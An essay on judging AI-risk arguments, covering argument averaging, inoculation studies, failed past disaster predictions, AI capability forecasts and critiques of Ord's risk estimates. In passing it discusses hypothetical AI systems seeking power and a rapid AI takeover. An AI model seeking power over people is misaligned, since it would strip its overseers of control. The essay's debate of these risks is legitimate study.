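Under Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply the likelihood ratios of independent arguments, not average them. Suppose she gives a claim even odds, then hears a strong argument with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her credence to 80%. Three independent weak arguments with a ratio of 1.2 each should raise it further, to about 87%. If she instead averages the four ratios, she gets 1.9, and her credence falls to 66%, even though each weak argument supports the claim.

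But weak arguments can also be evidence about the speaker. If they make her trust him less, so that the strong argument's ratio falls from 4 to 2, her credence should end up at about 78%, slightly below the 80% she would have reached from the strong argument alone. This result looks like averaging, even though she followed Bayes' rule.

Adding weak arguments can also suggest that the speaker has no more strong ones. A listener who hears only that a new railway would save half an hour may assume that it has other large benefits. If the politician then mentions minor points about curves and vibration, she may conclude that it doesn't. This is the faint-praise inference again, and it can be reasonable even if she trusts him completely.

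Obermaier and Koch's results don't show which of these happened, because they measured attitudes to the proposals and not what readers thought of the speaker or what other benefits they imagined. Readers had a fair reason to be suspicious of the health check, since a private hospital group was advertising its own service and few of them could verify its medical claim. The response to the railway is harder to justify in this way, because a quieter ride doesn't make the half-hour saving any smaller.

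Harris and colleagues found the opposite. The remark about punctuality helped James when it followed strong praise. They argue that this counts against averaging, which predicts that a weak remark does more damage after a strong one. Differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement. Harris and colleagues put the strong argument first, used a single weak remark and asked for a rating after each argument. Obermaier and Koch put three or four weak arguments first and asked for one rating at the end. Until an experiment varies the order and number of arguments separately, it is too early to say that people generally average.

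Obermaier and Koch also chose topics that readers would not care much about. They suggest that people who care about an issue may find objectively weak arguments fairly strong, and so add them to their case. If so, a list of AI risk arguments that impresses committed supporters could put off everyone else.

### What a long list suggests about the speaker

*15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes three experiments on whether giving more arguments helps when all of them are reasonable. In the first, 369 people saw a social media post with either three or nine reasons to buy a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer knew more about the coffee but was more biased. They liked the brand slightly better, but were no more interested in trying it.

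The other two experiments used restaurant reviews. Readers who saw ten positive reviews from one person, rather than a single review, again thought the reviewer more expert but also more biased. These impressions roughly cancelled out, and the readers were no keener on the restaurant. How many is too many depends on the setting. Most participants expected a reviewer to post one review of a restaurant, and even a second made them suspect bias. Readers of a long report presumably expect more than one argument.

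Catapano also describes an older experiment in which students read an editorial supporting a campus policy with three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with more at stake read carefully and found nine weak arguments less persuasive than three. Averaging can't explain either result with weak arguments, because nine equally weak arguments have the same average as three. The students with little at stake seem to have just counted the arguments. The careful readers may have wondered why a writer with nine arguments had no better ones.

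Doubt about one claim doesn't always spread to another, even when both come from the same person. In *Where there's smoke, there's fire* (2015), mock jurors read a transcript in which a six-year-old girl accused a school janitor of abuse. Some read only her main allegation, and others also read one or two less plausible ones. The extra allegations did not reduce belief in the main one, although the researchers had expected them to. Jurors who read them didn't think the girl less honest or less mentally capable either. However, nobody had refuted the extra allegations, and jurors may be more forgiving of a small child than of a scientist or a company.

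### Inoculation against arguments

Scott Alexander described an "inoculation effect" in which people who have seen a terrible argument refuted become harder to persuade with a good one. Psychologists began studying a similar effect around 1960. William McGuire compared people's most widely shared beliefs to a patient raised in a germ-free room. Hardly anyone challenges the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal, so those who hold it have no practice defending it. Hearing a few objections along with their refutations might work like a vaccine.

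Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) tested whether hearing some counterarguments refuted protects a belief against counterarguments in general, including ones that nobody has mentioned yet. They found that it did, although the protection was weaker than against the counterarguments people had already heard refuted.

This is close to a test of whether doubt spreads through a family of arguments. A man who thinks AI is harmless might hear someone refute a silly story about robot armies, then a week later hear a careful argument about engineered pathogens. If the earlier refutation makes him resist the new argument, doubt has spread to an argument that the refutation never addressed.

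*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports a different result from an experiment with 168 students at the University of Illinois. It used four health beliefs that almost everyone accepted, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read refutations of two objections to a belief, for example that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. They also read an attack on the belief that used either the same objections or new ones, such as that the visits would turn people into hypochondriacs.

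On a 15-point scale, students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.4 on average, and those who read only an attack on it rated it 9.9. Students who read the attack and refutations of the same objections rated it about 12.2. When the attack used new objections that the refutations had not covered, the refutations gave no protection, and the rating was about 9.8. Whether students read the refutations before or after the attack made little difference. Students who read both the refutations and some positive arguments for the belief rated it about 11.5 after an attack that used new objections.

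McGuire suspected that timing explained the result. In the two earlier studies that had found protection against new objections, the attack came two days or a week after the refutations, while this study took place in a single session. He suggested that hearing objections alerts people to the weakness of their belief, and that they then need time to think of reasons for it. Positive arguments supply those reasons immediately.

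Later research supports the finding of general protection but not this explanation for it. A meta-analysis of 54 inoculation tests found that refutations protected beliefs about equally well against the refuted arguments and different ones. Protection was no stronger after a moderate delay than immediately, and it weakened after about two weeks. Making people feel that their belief was under threat did not significantly increase their resistance, although that feeling was supposed to motivate them to defend the belief.

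So the effect does seem to extend to arguments that nobody has refuted, but people can resist a new argument without doubting it. The man who thinks AI is harmless might resist the argument about pathogens because he now distrusts all warnings about AI, or because the story about robots prompted him to think of good reasons for his own view. McGuire's results fit either explanation, because he measured how firmly students held a belief after an attack, not how convincing they found the attack.

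His refutations also opened with a statement that the belief was obviously true and that people occasionally made misguided attacks on it. A student who trusted this statement had some reason to dismiss any later attack. Similarly, a critic might show that one story about AI is impossible and add that all such stories are nonsense, but only the first part is a refutation. To measure the effect of refutation alone, researchers would need a third party who explains what is wrong with one argument and doesn't comment on the others.

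McGuire's materials can't be used to judge whether the students were right to resist, because he told them after the experiment that he had written the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. A justified response would have to take into account whether the objections to yearly check-ups depend on each other. The claims that check-ups would swamp clinics and that they would make people hypochondriacs are both objections to check-ups, but they are independent, so showing that clinics have plenty of room is no reason to think that patients won't become anxious.

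McGuire also warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to look for supporting arguments, and may prefer not to hear objections. This description fits much of the audience for AI risk arguments better than it fits McGuire's students, whose views on brushing their teeth he tested.

### Better judgment or general distrust

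Recent inoculation research mostly concerns misinformation. Researchers use short videos or games to teach people how others might try to manipulate them, an approach also called prebunking. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. Both games and videos consistently made people better at telling credible content from manipulative content.

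In signal detection theory, the ability to tell true claims from false ones is separate from a general tendency to reject claims. Suppose two people each read ten true and ten false headlines. One rejects eight of the false headlines and two of the true ones, while the other rejects eight of each. Both catch eight false headlines, but the second person can't tell true headlines from false ones at all.

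Some measures can't distinguish people who have become better at spotting misleading content from people who have started to distrust everything. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, assessed how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it. Either change could lower both scores.

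The protection from inoculation also fades. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research in which the effects dropped fastest in the first few days and lasted longest in people who remembered the lesson well. Participants could apply the lesson to unfamiliar examples of misinformation.

Distrust that spreads from one refuted argument to others can be justified. Someone who learns to recognise an invented expert has good reason to distrust every article that relies on one, whether it calls AI deadly or harmless, because the articles share a flaw, but this gives her no reason to distrust an article that cites real experiments. An experiment on AI risk could test whether people make this distinction by refuting one bad argument and then asking them to judge several others, some with the same flaw and some without it. People who had learned to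 recognise the flaw would lose trust only in the arguments that had it, while people who had become suspicious in general would lose trust in all of them.

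## Past predictions of disaster as evidence about AI

People who have seen many warnings come to nothing often discount the next one before they look at the argument for it. A careful version of their reasoning goes like this:

1. For about a century, respected people have confidently predicted that some technology or trend would soon wreck civilisation.
2. Whenever enough time has passed to check, they have turned out to be wrong.
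3. Predictions of AI catastrophe resemble these earlier predictions.
4. So predictions of AI catastrophe deserve a low credence.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, gives many examples of the first two steps. Between the world wars, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War then ended with scarcely a shot fired. Mueller says that the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and that AI is the threat they have left.

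In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor defends the third step. He sees one pattern in the fears of nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Intellectuals work out that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, which requires much shakier assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats, and the public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. Landau-Taylor thinks that warnings about AI make the same unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

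But he stops before the fourth step. He says that people should judge each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend, and he treats the pattern as a reason to insist on a complete argument, which is fair. How a warning spreads can't show that it is false, just as people's garbled versions of evolution can't show that biologists are wrong.

### What a failed prediction shows

Some predictions fail because people act on them. If a doctor warns a man that his blood pressure will kill him, and he takes the pills and lives, the doctor was not wrong about the danger. Landau-Taylor's own examples include cases like this. Wealthy countries forced industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Mueller approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If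 restraint kept the peace, the nuclear danger may have been real.

An alarmist could abuse this excuse by taking credit for every disaster that didn't happen. It is only valid if there is evidence that the warning, or the action it prompted, prevented the disaster. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s. According to Landau-Taylor, food is far more abundant now because of the ordinary workings of industry, so Ehrlich's failed prediction is stronger evidence against predictions of disaster than the ozone warnings are.

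A failed prediction also counts more against a confident forecaster than against a cautious one. Morgenthau was certain, and 47 years later he looks badly wrong. If someone else had said in 1979 that the chance of a nuclear war was 5% a year, the probability of getting through 47 years without one would be 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%, so the absence of a nuclear war is fairly strong evidence against that estimate too. If the estimate had been 1% a year, the probability would be about 62%, and the absence of a war would be hardly any evidence against it, even though a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century.

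Mueller complains that today's AI alarmists are more guarded than Morgenthau, because if they give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade and it doesn't, they can claim to have been 90% right. He is correct that a single forecast like this can't be proven wrong, but a large set of them can be tested. If forecasters give a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated disasters, about five should happen, and the probability that none do is about half a percent. Nobody can run this test on human extinction, but it would work on smaller disasters.

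### Coffee and the chain reaction

Public arguments about AI usually cite one or two old fears instead of a long record. Yann LeCun, for example, has compared the fear of AI to past fears of coffee. Scott Alexander replied in 2024 on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't see how this was supposed to be an argument. He reads it as claiming that AI must be safe because someone once wrongly worried about coffee. He thinks we could equally say that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. A single false alarm tells us nothing new, since everyone already knew that false alarms happen.

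Perhaps the example is meant to remind listeners of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answers that people have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco, which killed huge numbers of people, and lead in petrol, which poisoned children. To use past panics as a guide, we would need to know whether needless alarm is more common than neglected danger, and Alexander doubts that anyone has counted or could.

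He then admits that he liked a similar argument. The physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story to warn against being too sure that superhuman AI is impossible. But scientists were right that perpetual motion was impossible. The Rutherford story refutes someone who is completely certain that superhuman AI can't exist, just as the coffee story refutes someone who thinks every alarm is justified, but few people hold either view.

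Someone who goes looking for a false alarm will also find one either way, like the critic who searched ten laboratory warnings.

A 2025 essay called *The Doomers Were Right*, by the pseudonymous writer algon33, argues instead that the old fears often came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people worse at reciting epic poems from memory, and coffee houses were breeding grounds for revolution, as Alexander also notes in a footnote. The essay concedes that many details of the warnings were wrong and that the changes were worth it overall.

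Readers objected in the comments that this essay also picks its cases, leaving out, for example, the dozens of people who announced a date for the Rapture. One reader asked for data that nobody had selected to make a point. Another thought the essay mixed up two kinds of warning, since predicting that television will ruin people's ability to read is different from predicting that everyone will die. Warnings about social decline have a better record, but warnings about extinction from AI have more in common with predictions of the Rapture.

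### Two attempts to count

Researchers have tried to count predictions of disaster instead of relying on anecdotes. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, reviewed 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The figures here come from *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predictions had expired, and all were wrong. The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away.

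This is the best numerical support for the argument from failed predictions, but it contains fewer than 48 independent failures, because Ehrlich and the future King Charles each made such predictions repeatedly. Charles warned that ecosystems would collapse if people failed to act by a certain date, then set a new date when the old one passed. Such warnings are hard to grade because the deadline for preventing a collapse can pass years before the collapse would happen. About 81% of scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with less than half of other people's. Forecasts that didn't mention it were easier to find online, so someone who knows only the famous predictions has seen an unusually reckless sample.

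Even 48 failures out of 48 wouldn't justify a credence of zero in the next prediction. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 48 attempts, the rule gives 1/50, or 2%. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, which is very generous to people who predict the apocalypse, so the figure isn't a serious estimate. But 2% is within the 0.4% to 5% range that AI Impacts reported for the median expert on AI. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million needs a reason besides this record.

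A second count seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Only four met their definition. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for about another third.

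This result is largely due to the definition. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was later at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but it didn't count because no government stopped the vaccinations. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer didn't count for the same reason. So the list contains more than four false alarms in the ordinary sense.

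Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that people ignored. Their 88 cases can't show that, because the list contains only alleged false alarms. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite problem. The case studies in its first volume were all about early warnings that nobody acted on, and the agency later added others, such as lead in petrol. To find out how often warnings are right, someone would have to list warnings as people make them, before anyone knows how they turn out.

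The 88 cases do show that many people who compile lists of false alarms are careless. If a third of the supposed false alarms were real dangers, readers should check such a list before using it to dismiss a new warning.

### Nobody records an extinction

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would be left to record it, so the record contains only failed predictions, whether the forecasters were good or bad. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning about particle collisions to asteroids and supervolcanoes, and conclude that past frequencies lead people to underestimate the probability of any disaster that would leave no observers.

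This excuses fewer failed predictions than it seems to, because most of those that Mueller and Landau-Taylor discuss were about war, famine or the collapse of civilisation. Many people would have survived such disasters and could have confirmed that the forecasters were right. Alexander notes that disasters on that scale have happened, such as the Black Death and the Second World War.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the excuse is weak even for extinction. He compares two studies of diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This shows nothing, since he would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. In the other, he picks ten young people who eat this way and all ten live to 100, which would be good evidence for the diet.

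To see which study our own situation resembles more, Thomas uses an example from Ćirković and colleagues. Before each generation there is some chance p of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption with probability q. Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.1. Survivors are likely to have had unusually few eruptions, because most histories with several eruptions have no survivors. The frequency they should expect to find in their past is:

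pq / (1 − p + pq) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true eruption rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe, so it seems survivors who find one eruption in eleven generations should multiply that frequency by 5.5.

Thomas replies that this ignores how unlikely they were to survive if eruptions were so common. If p is 0.5, the probability that eleven generations include exactly one eruption and that life survives it is about 0.0005. If p is 1/11, the probability is about 0.04, which is 72 times as high. The survivors' evidence therefore strongly favours the lower rate, and they can use the frequency they observe as a roughly reliable estimate of the true rate, just as someone can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it.

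If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely cause extinctions, and the failure of every past prediction of extinction is some evidence that people who make such predictions are usually wrong. Neither is much evidence about a new kind of danger, just as forty years of driving without a crash is very little evidence of how well someone would fly a plane. Humanity has no record of surviving machines far more capable than people because it has not yet lived with them.

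### Forecasts of what AI can do

Rode advises forecasters who want their big predictions believed to get small ones right first. AI forecasters have made many small predictions, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked how they had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and not by much.

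| What people were forecasting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
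| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most people's. However, the misses are not all independent, because one wrong guess about the pace of progress can make several forecasts wrong at once. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

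Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as it predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, so these forecasters, who are among the most worried about AI, were closer to the truth than most people who expected little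 to happen.

Lists with different rules can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public predictions, and by August only one of the five that had been settled was right. The failures included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions become loud partly by being extreme, so choosing the loudest favors ones that fail. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes further and excludes successes entirely. It includes only predictions that have failed or are still open.

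The archive is still a useful reminder that AI researchers used to make the reverse mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. That did happen, but not until 1997. The archive also includes I. J. Good, who said that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. That failure is a reason to distrust his timing, but his argument that such a machine could improve itself didn't depend on the date.

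Todd's figures weaken one common reason for grouping AI catastrophe with past false alarms, which is that the technology is mostly hype. Nearly all arguments for AI risk depend on the premise that AI will become very capable, and over the last 18 months its capabilities have grown more than most forecasters expected. The figures don't show that AI will be dangerous, because they measure only what AI can do, and a system can be brilliant at mathematics without harming anyone.

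### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely a new case is. Predictions of AI catastrophe belong to many reference classes. One is predictions of the end of the world, which have a terrible record. Another is warnings about new technologies, which have a mixed record, since those about lead in petrol were right and those about vaccines were mostly wrong. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a second species could point to what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Each side can choose the class that supports its view, and counting the cases more carefully won't settle which class is right.

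A set of past cases can mislead even when it has no exceptions. Hansen and Tickner describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu in January 1976, and one of them died. American health officials knew that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics had also come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, some of whom died as a result. The epidemic never came. The record that supported this alarm had as few exceptions as the record that people now cite against alarm about AI.

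A better way to choose is to ask what went wrong in the earlier predictions and whether the new one repeats the mistake. Fischbeck thinks climate forecasters often have solid science behind them but go wrong when they predict how physical events will affect people. The sea may rise as predicted without causing an apocalyptic flood, because people adapt. The interwar forecasters made a similar mistake. They were right that bombers would devastate cities, but European civilisation survived the Second World War, which killed around 7% of Europeans by Landau-Taylor's estimate.

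Forecasts about AI show signs of the same gap. Test scores have risen faster than almost anyone expected, but Todd notes that, as most forecasters predicted, the large effects on employment and economic growth have not arrived. The record of failed predictions is therefore a good reason to ask whether someone who predicts an AI catastrophe has underestimated how people would respond. The question is hardest to answer for stories that unfold over many years, such as the one in which robots slowly take over the farmland, because voters and governments would have time to notice that people were starving. It is easier to answer for a takeover that succeeds before anyone can react, but whoever predicts one has to show that an AI system could move that fast.

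## Whether an error in one risk estimate discredits the others

Some people who warn of catastrophe put a number on it, and a number can be wrong by a measurable amount. The best-known set of numbers comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper on flawed safety arguments. In his 2020 book *The Precipice* he estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. His total is about 1 in 6. A forum user called MichaelA discusses these figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*:

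| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology and permanent dictatorships | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if Ord's figure for climate change is far too high, replacing it with zero would barely change his total, because AI alone accounts for more than half of it. The error matters much more if it is also a reason to distrust his figure for AI.

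### From climate change to AI

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most explicit attempt to draw lessons about other risks from one bad estimate. He shares many of the moral views of effective altruists but thinks their estimates of existential risk are much too high. *Blog update* (Thorstad 2023) outlines his series "Exaggerating the risks", which begins with Ord's figure for climate change.

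Thorstad first argues that Ord gives too little support for the figure, which in Pollock's terms is an undercutting objection. In three more posts, he goes further and argues that no credible science supports a large near-term risk from crop failure, heat stress, rising seas, tipping points or a runaway greenhouse effect, and that evidence from ancient climates doesn't support one either. He relies on John Halstead's book-length report, *Climate change and longtermism*, which found that the chance of 6°C of warming under current policies had fallen from over 10% to well below 1%. Halstead still expects floods, droughts and dangerous heat, mostly in poorer countries. He thinks burning all fossil fuels would most likely cause 7°C of warming.

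Thorstad drew three lessons from the climate posts. Risk estimates can be too high by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. The evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. The third lesson is that discussion moves from dangers scientists can check to dangers they can't, which he calls a "regression to the inscrutable". He then turned to a report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and later to engineered pandemics.

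Thorstad has separate reasons for doubting the estimate for AI, and doesn't claim that it must be wrong because the one for climate was. He had reviewed Carlsmith's report before he wrote the posts about it, and had put the risk at about 0.00002%, or one in five million. He has since developed his reasons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. But money would help him achieve many of his goals too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently.

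Some of his evidence for doubting that claim is weak. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but is much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act over weeks of unsupervised work. Still, anyone can assess this argument without having an opinion about sea levels.

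### What the two estimates share

Ord made both the climate change and AI estimates. MichaelA reports that just learning Ord's figures moved his views quite significantly towards them, because Ord is clearly intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer than he had. A reader who trusts the AI figure on these grounds should trust it less if the climate figure is badly wrong. However, Halstead published his correction on the effective altruism movement's own forum, so the mistake is poor evidence that everyone in the movement exaggerates.

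The two estimates share very little evidence. Halstead's findings about crops and temperatures have no bearing on whether an AI system would try to seize control, the scenario Ord considers most plausible. Ord's worry about engineered pandemics has a different basis from both. In an interview quoted in Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), Ord says that as biotechnology gets easier to use, the people who can use it are more likely to include someone who wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

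Ord's estimates share part of their method, since each is his personal judgment after reading the evidence. He warns readers not to treat any of them as precise or completely objective, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA's first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" A commenter suggested that Ord had rounded many of his figures to the nearest power of ten, which can change a number by at most a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). If the climate figure is a hundred times too high, Ord was far too confident in his margin of error, and readers should widen the margins around his other figures too. For a risk he puts at 1 in 10, a hundredfold error could only be an overestimate, because a probability can't exceed 1.

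Thorstad has explained that he started with the climate estimate because climate change is one of the easier risks to check and because a widely cited figure looked much too high. An error that a critic finds by looking for one is weaker evidence against the remaining estimates than an error in a randomly chosen estimate, as with the laboratory's ten warnings.

The "regression to the inscrutable" is a fair complaint about anyone who defended a high estimate of climate risk, lost the argument and only then said that AI was the real danger. Ord doesn't fit this description, since his table already had AI as a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. But Thorstad is right to worry about risks that are hard to check. If Ord made a large mistake where the evidence is fairly good, he could easily have made one where it is poor.

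### The optimizer's curse

Another argument that the estimate for AI is too high relies on the optimizer's curse, and doesn't require finding a mistake in any other estimate. The optimizer's curse is that when people choose the highest of several uncertain estimates, they tend to choose one that is too high. Suppose ten jars each hold 500 sweets, and a girl guesses how many are in each. Her guesses are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. If she picks the jar with the highest guess, say 640, she will get 140 fewer sweets than she expected.

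The same thing can happen when the options really do differ. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, gives an example with two threats. Threat A has a 0.25% chance of wiping out humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. A researcher estimates B almost correctly at 1.1% but puts A at 2%, which is eight times too high, so A now looks like the greater danger.

Companies that bid for contracts or oil fields face a version of this problem. The winner is often whoever most overestimated what the contract or field was worth, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. The pseudonymous blogger titotal thinks people who rank existential risks should lower their top estimate for the same reason.

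### A model with 100 threats

To find out how large the effect could be, titotal built a simple simulation.

1. The computer creates 100 threats and gives each a true probability of causing extinction. These come from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones are rare. With the exponent that titotal uses, 2, and a minimum of one in ten million, each true probability is 10⁻⁷ / u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. About ten of the 100 threats have a probability above one in a million, and about one is above 1 in 100,000.

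2. An imaginary researcher estimates each probability and makes errors. The computer multiplies the true value by 10ᵉ, where e comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the estimates are therefore within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.

3. The researcher ranks the threats and picks the one with the highest estimate. In one run, the top estimate was 6.64% and the true probability was 0.00002%.

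4. The computer repeats all this several thousand times. The median result is that the top estimate is about 60,000 times too high.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. The largest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Here that is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 80,000. The true probabilities vary much less than the errors, so the top-ranked threat usually has the largest error, or close to it.

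The number of threats matters a great deal, and Ord's book gives estimates for only about ten. titotal argues that the count should include threats that people considered and dismissed. One is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-replicating machines could consume everything on Earth. Someone may have ruled it out with a quick calculation or because a colleague thought it unlikely. If that calculation had overestimated the risk, grey goo would be on the list. titotal is right, although nobody knows how many ideas people have dismissed this way.

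The same point applies to people who say they have only ever estimated the risk from AI. They didn't choose AI at random. Other people had already ranked it near the top of the list of risks, which is why surveys cover AI more often than supervolcanoes.

### Changing the assumptions

titotal changed the assumptions one at a time, and then several together.

| Assumption | How far the top estimate is too high (median) |
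|---|---|
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| 100 threats | About 100,000 times in this test, 60,000 in the main run |
| 1,000 threats | About 1,000,000 times |
| Standard deviation of errors one order of magnitude smaller or larger | About 100 times less or more than in the main run |
| Every threat underestimated by an average factor of 1,000 | Still at least 10 times |
| Power-law exponent of 1.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 | Over 100 times |
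| 1,000 threats, exponent of 3 and errors with a standard deviation of 3 | About a trillion times |

Raising only the exponent, from 2 to 4, made little difference. The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined several favourable assumptions, including few threats, small errors and a strong tendency to underestimate danger.

In another test, half the threats were "grounded", with estimates off by about one order of magnitude, and half were "speculative", with estimates off by about two. The true probabilities for both groups came from the same distribution. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI only 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal suggests that if Ord also thinks estimates of AI risk are much less certain than those of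 nuclear risk, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger.

That conclusion assumes that, before estimating any threats, we should expect speculative ones to be no more dangerous than grounded ones. Someone who thinks that machines more capable than humans are an unusually dangerous invention would not accept that assumption.

titotal is open about the model's weaknesses. The choice of a power law is the one he trusts least. Deaths from earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but those compare events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. Nobody can check the results against real extinctions either. titotal says that the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than his figure, and that a threat can be worth preventing even if it would never kill everyone.

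### What other people said about the model

A commenter, dan.pandori, replied under titotal's post that the choice of numbers fully explains the result. In the example run, the true dangers differed by a factor of only about 100, while the errors covered eight orders of magnitude. dan.pandori thought the range of true dangers was much too small and the range of errors probably too large. titotal then tried the smaller exponent and smaller errors shown in the table. In one such run the true probabilities covered seven orders of magnitude, and over many runs the median overestimate was still by a factor of more than 100.

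This shows that the effect persists when the numbers change, but 60,000 is far larger than 100. If Ord's 1 in 10 is 100 times too high, the risk from AI is 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. If it is 60,000 times too high, the risk is about 1 in 600,000.

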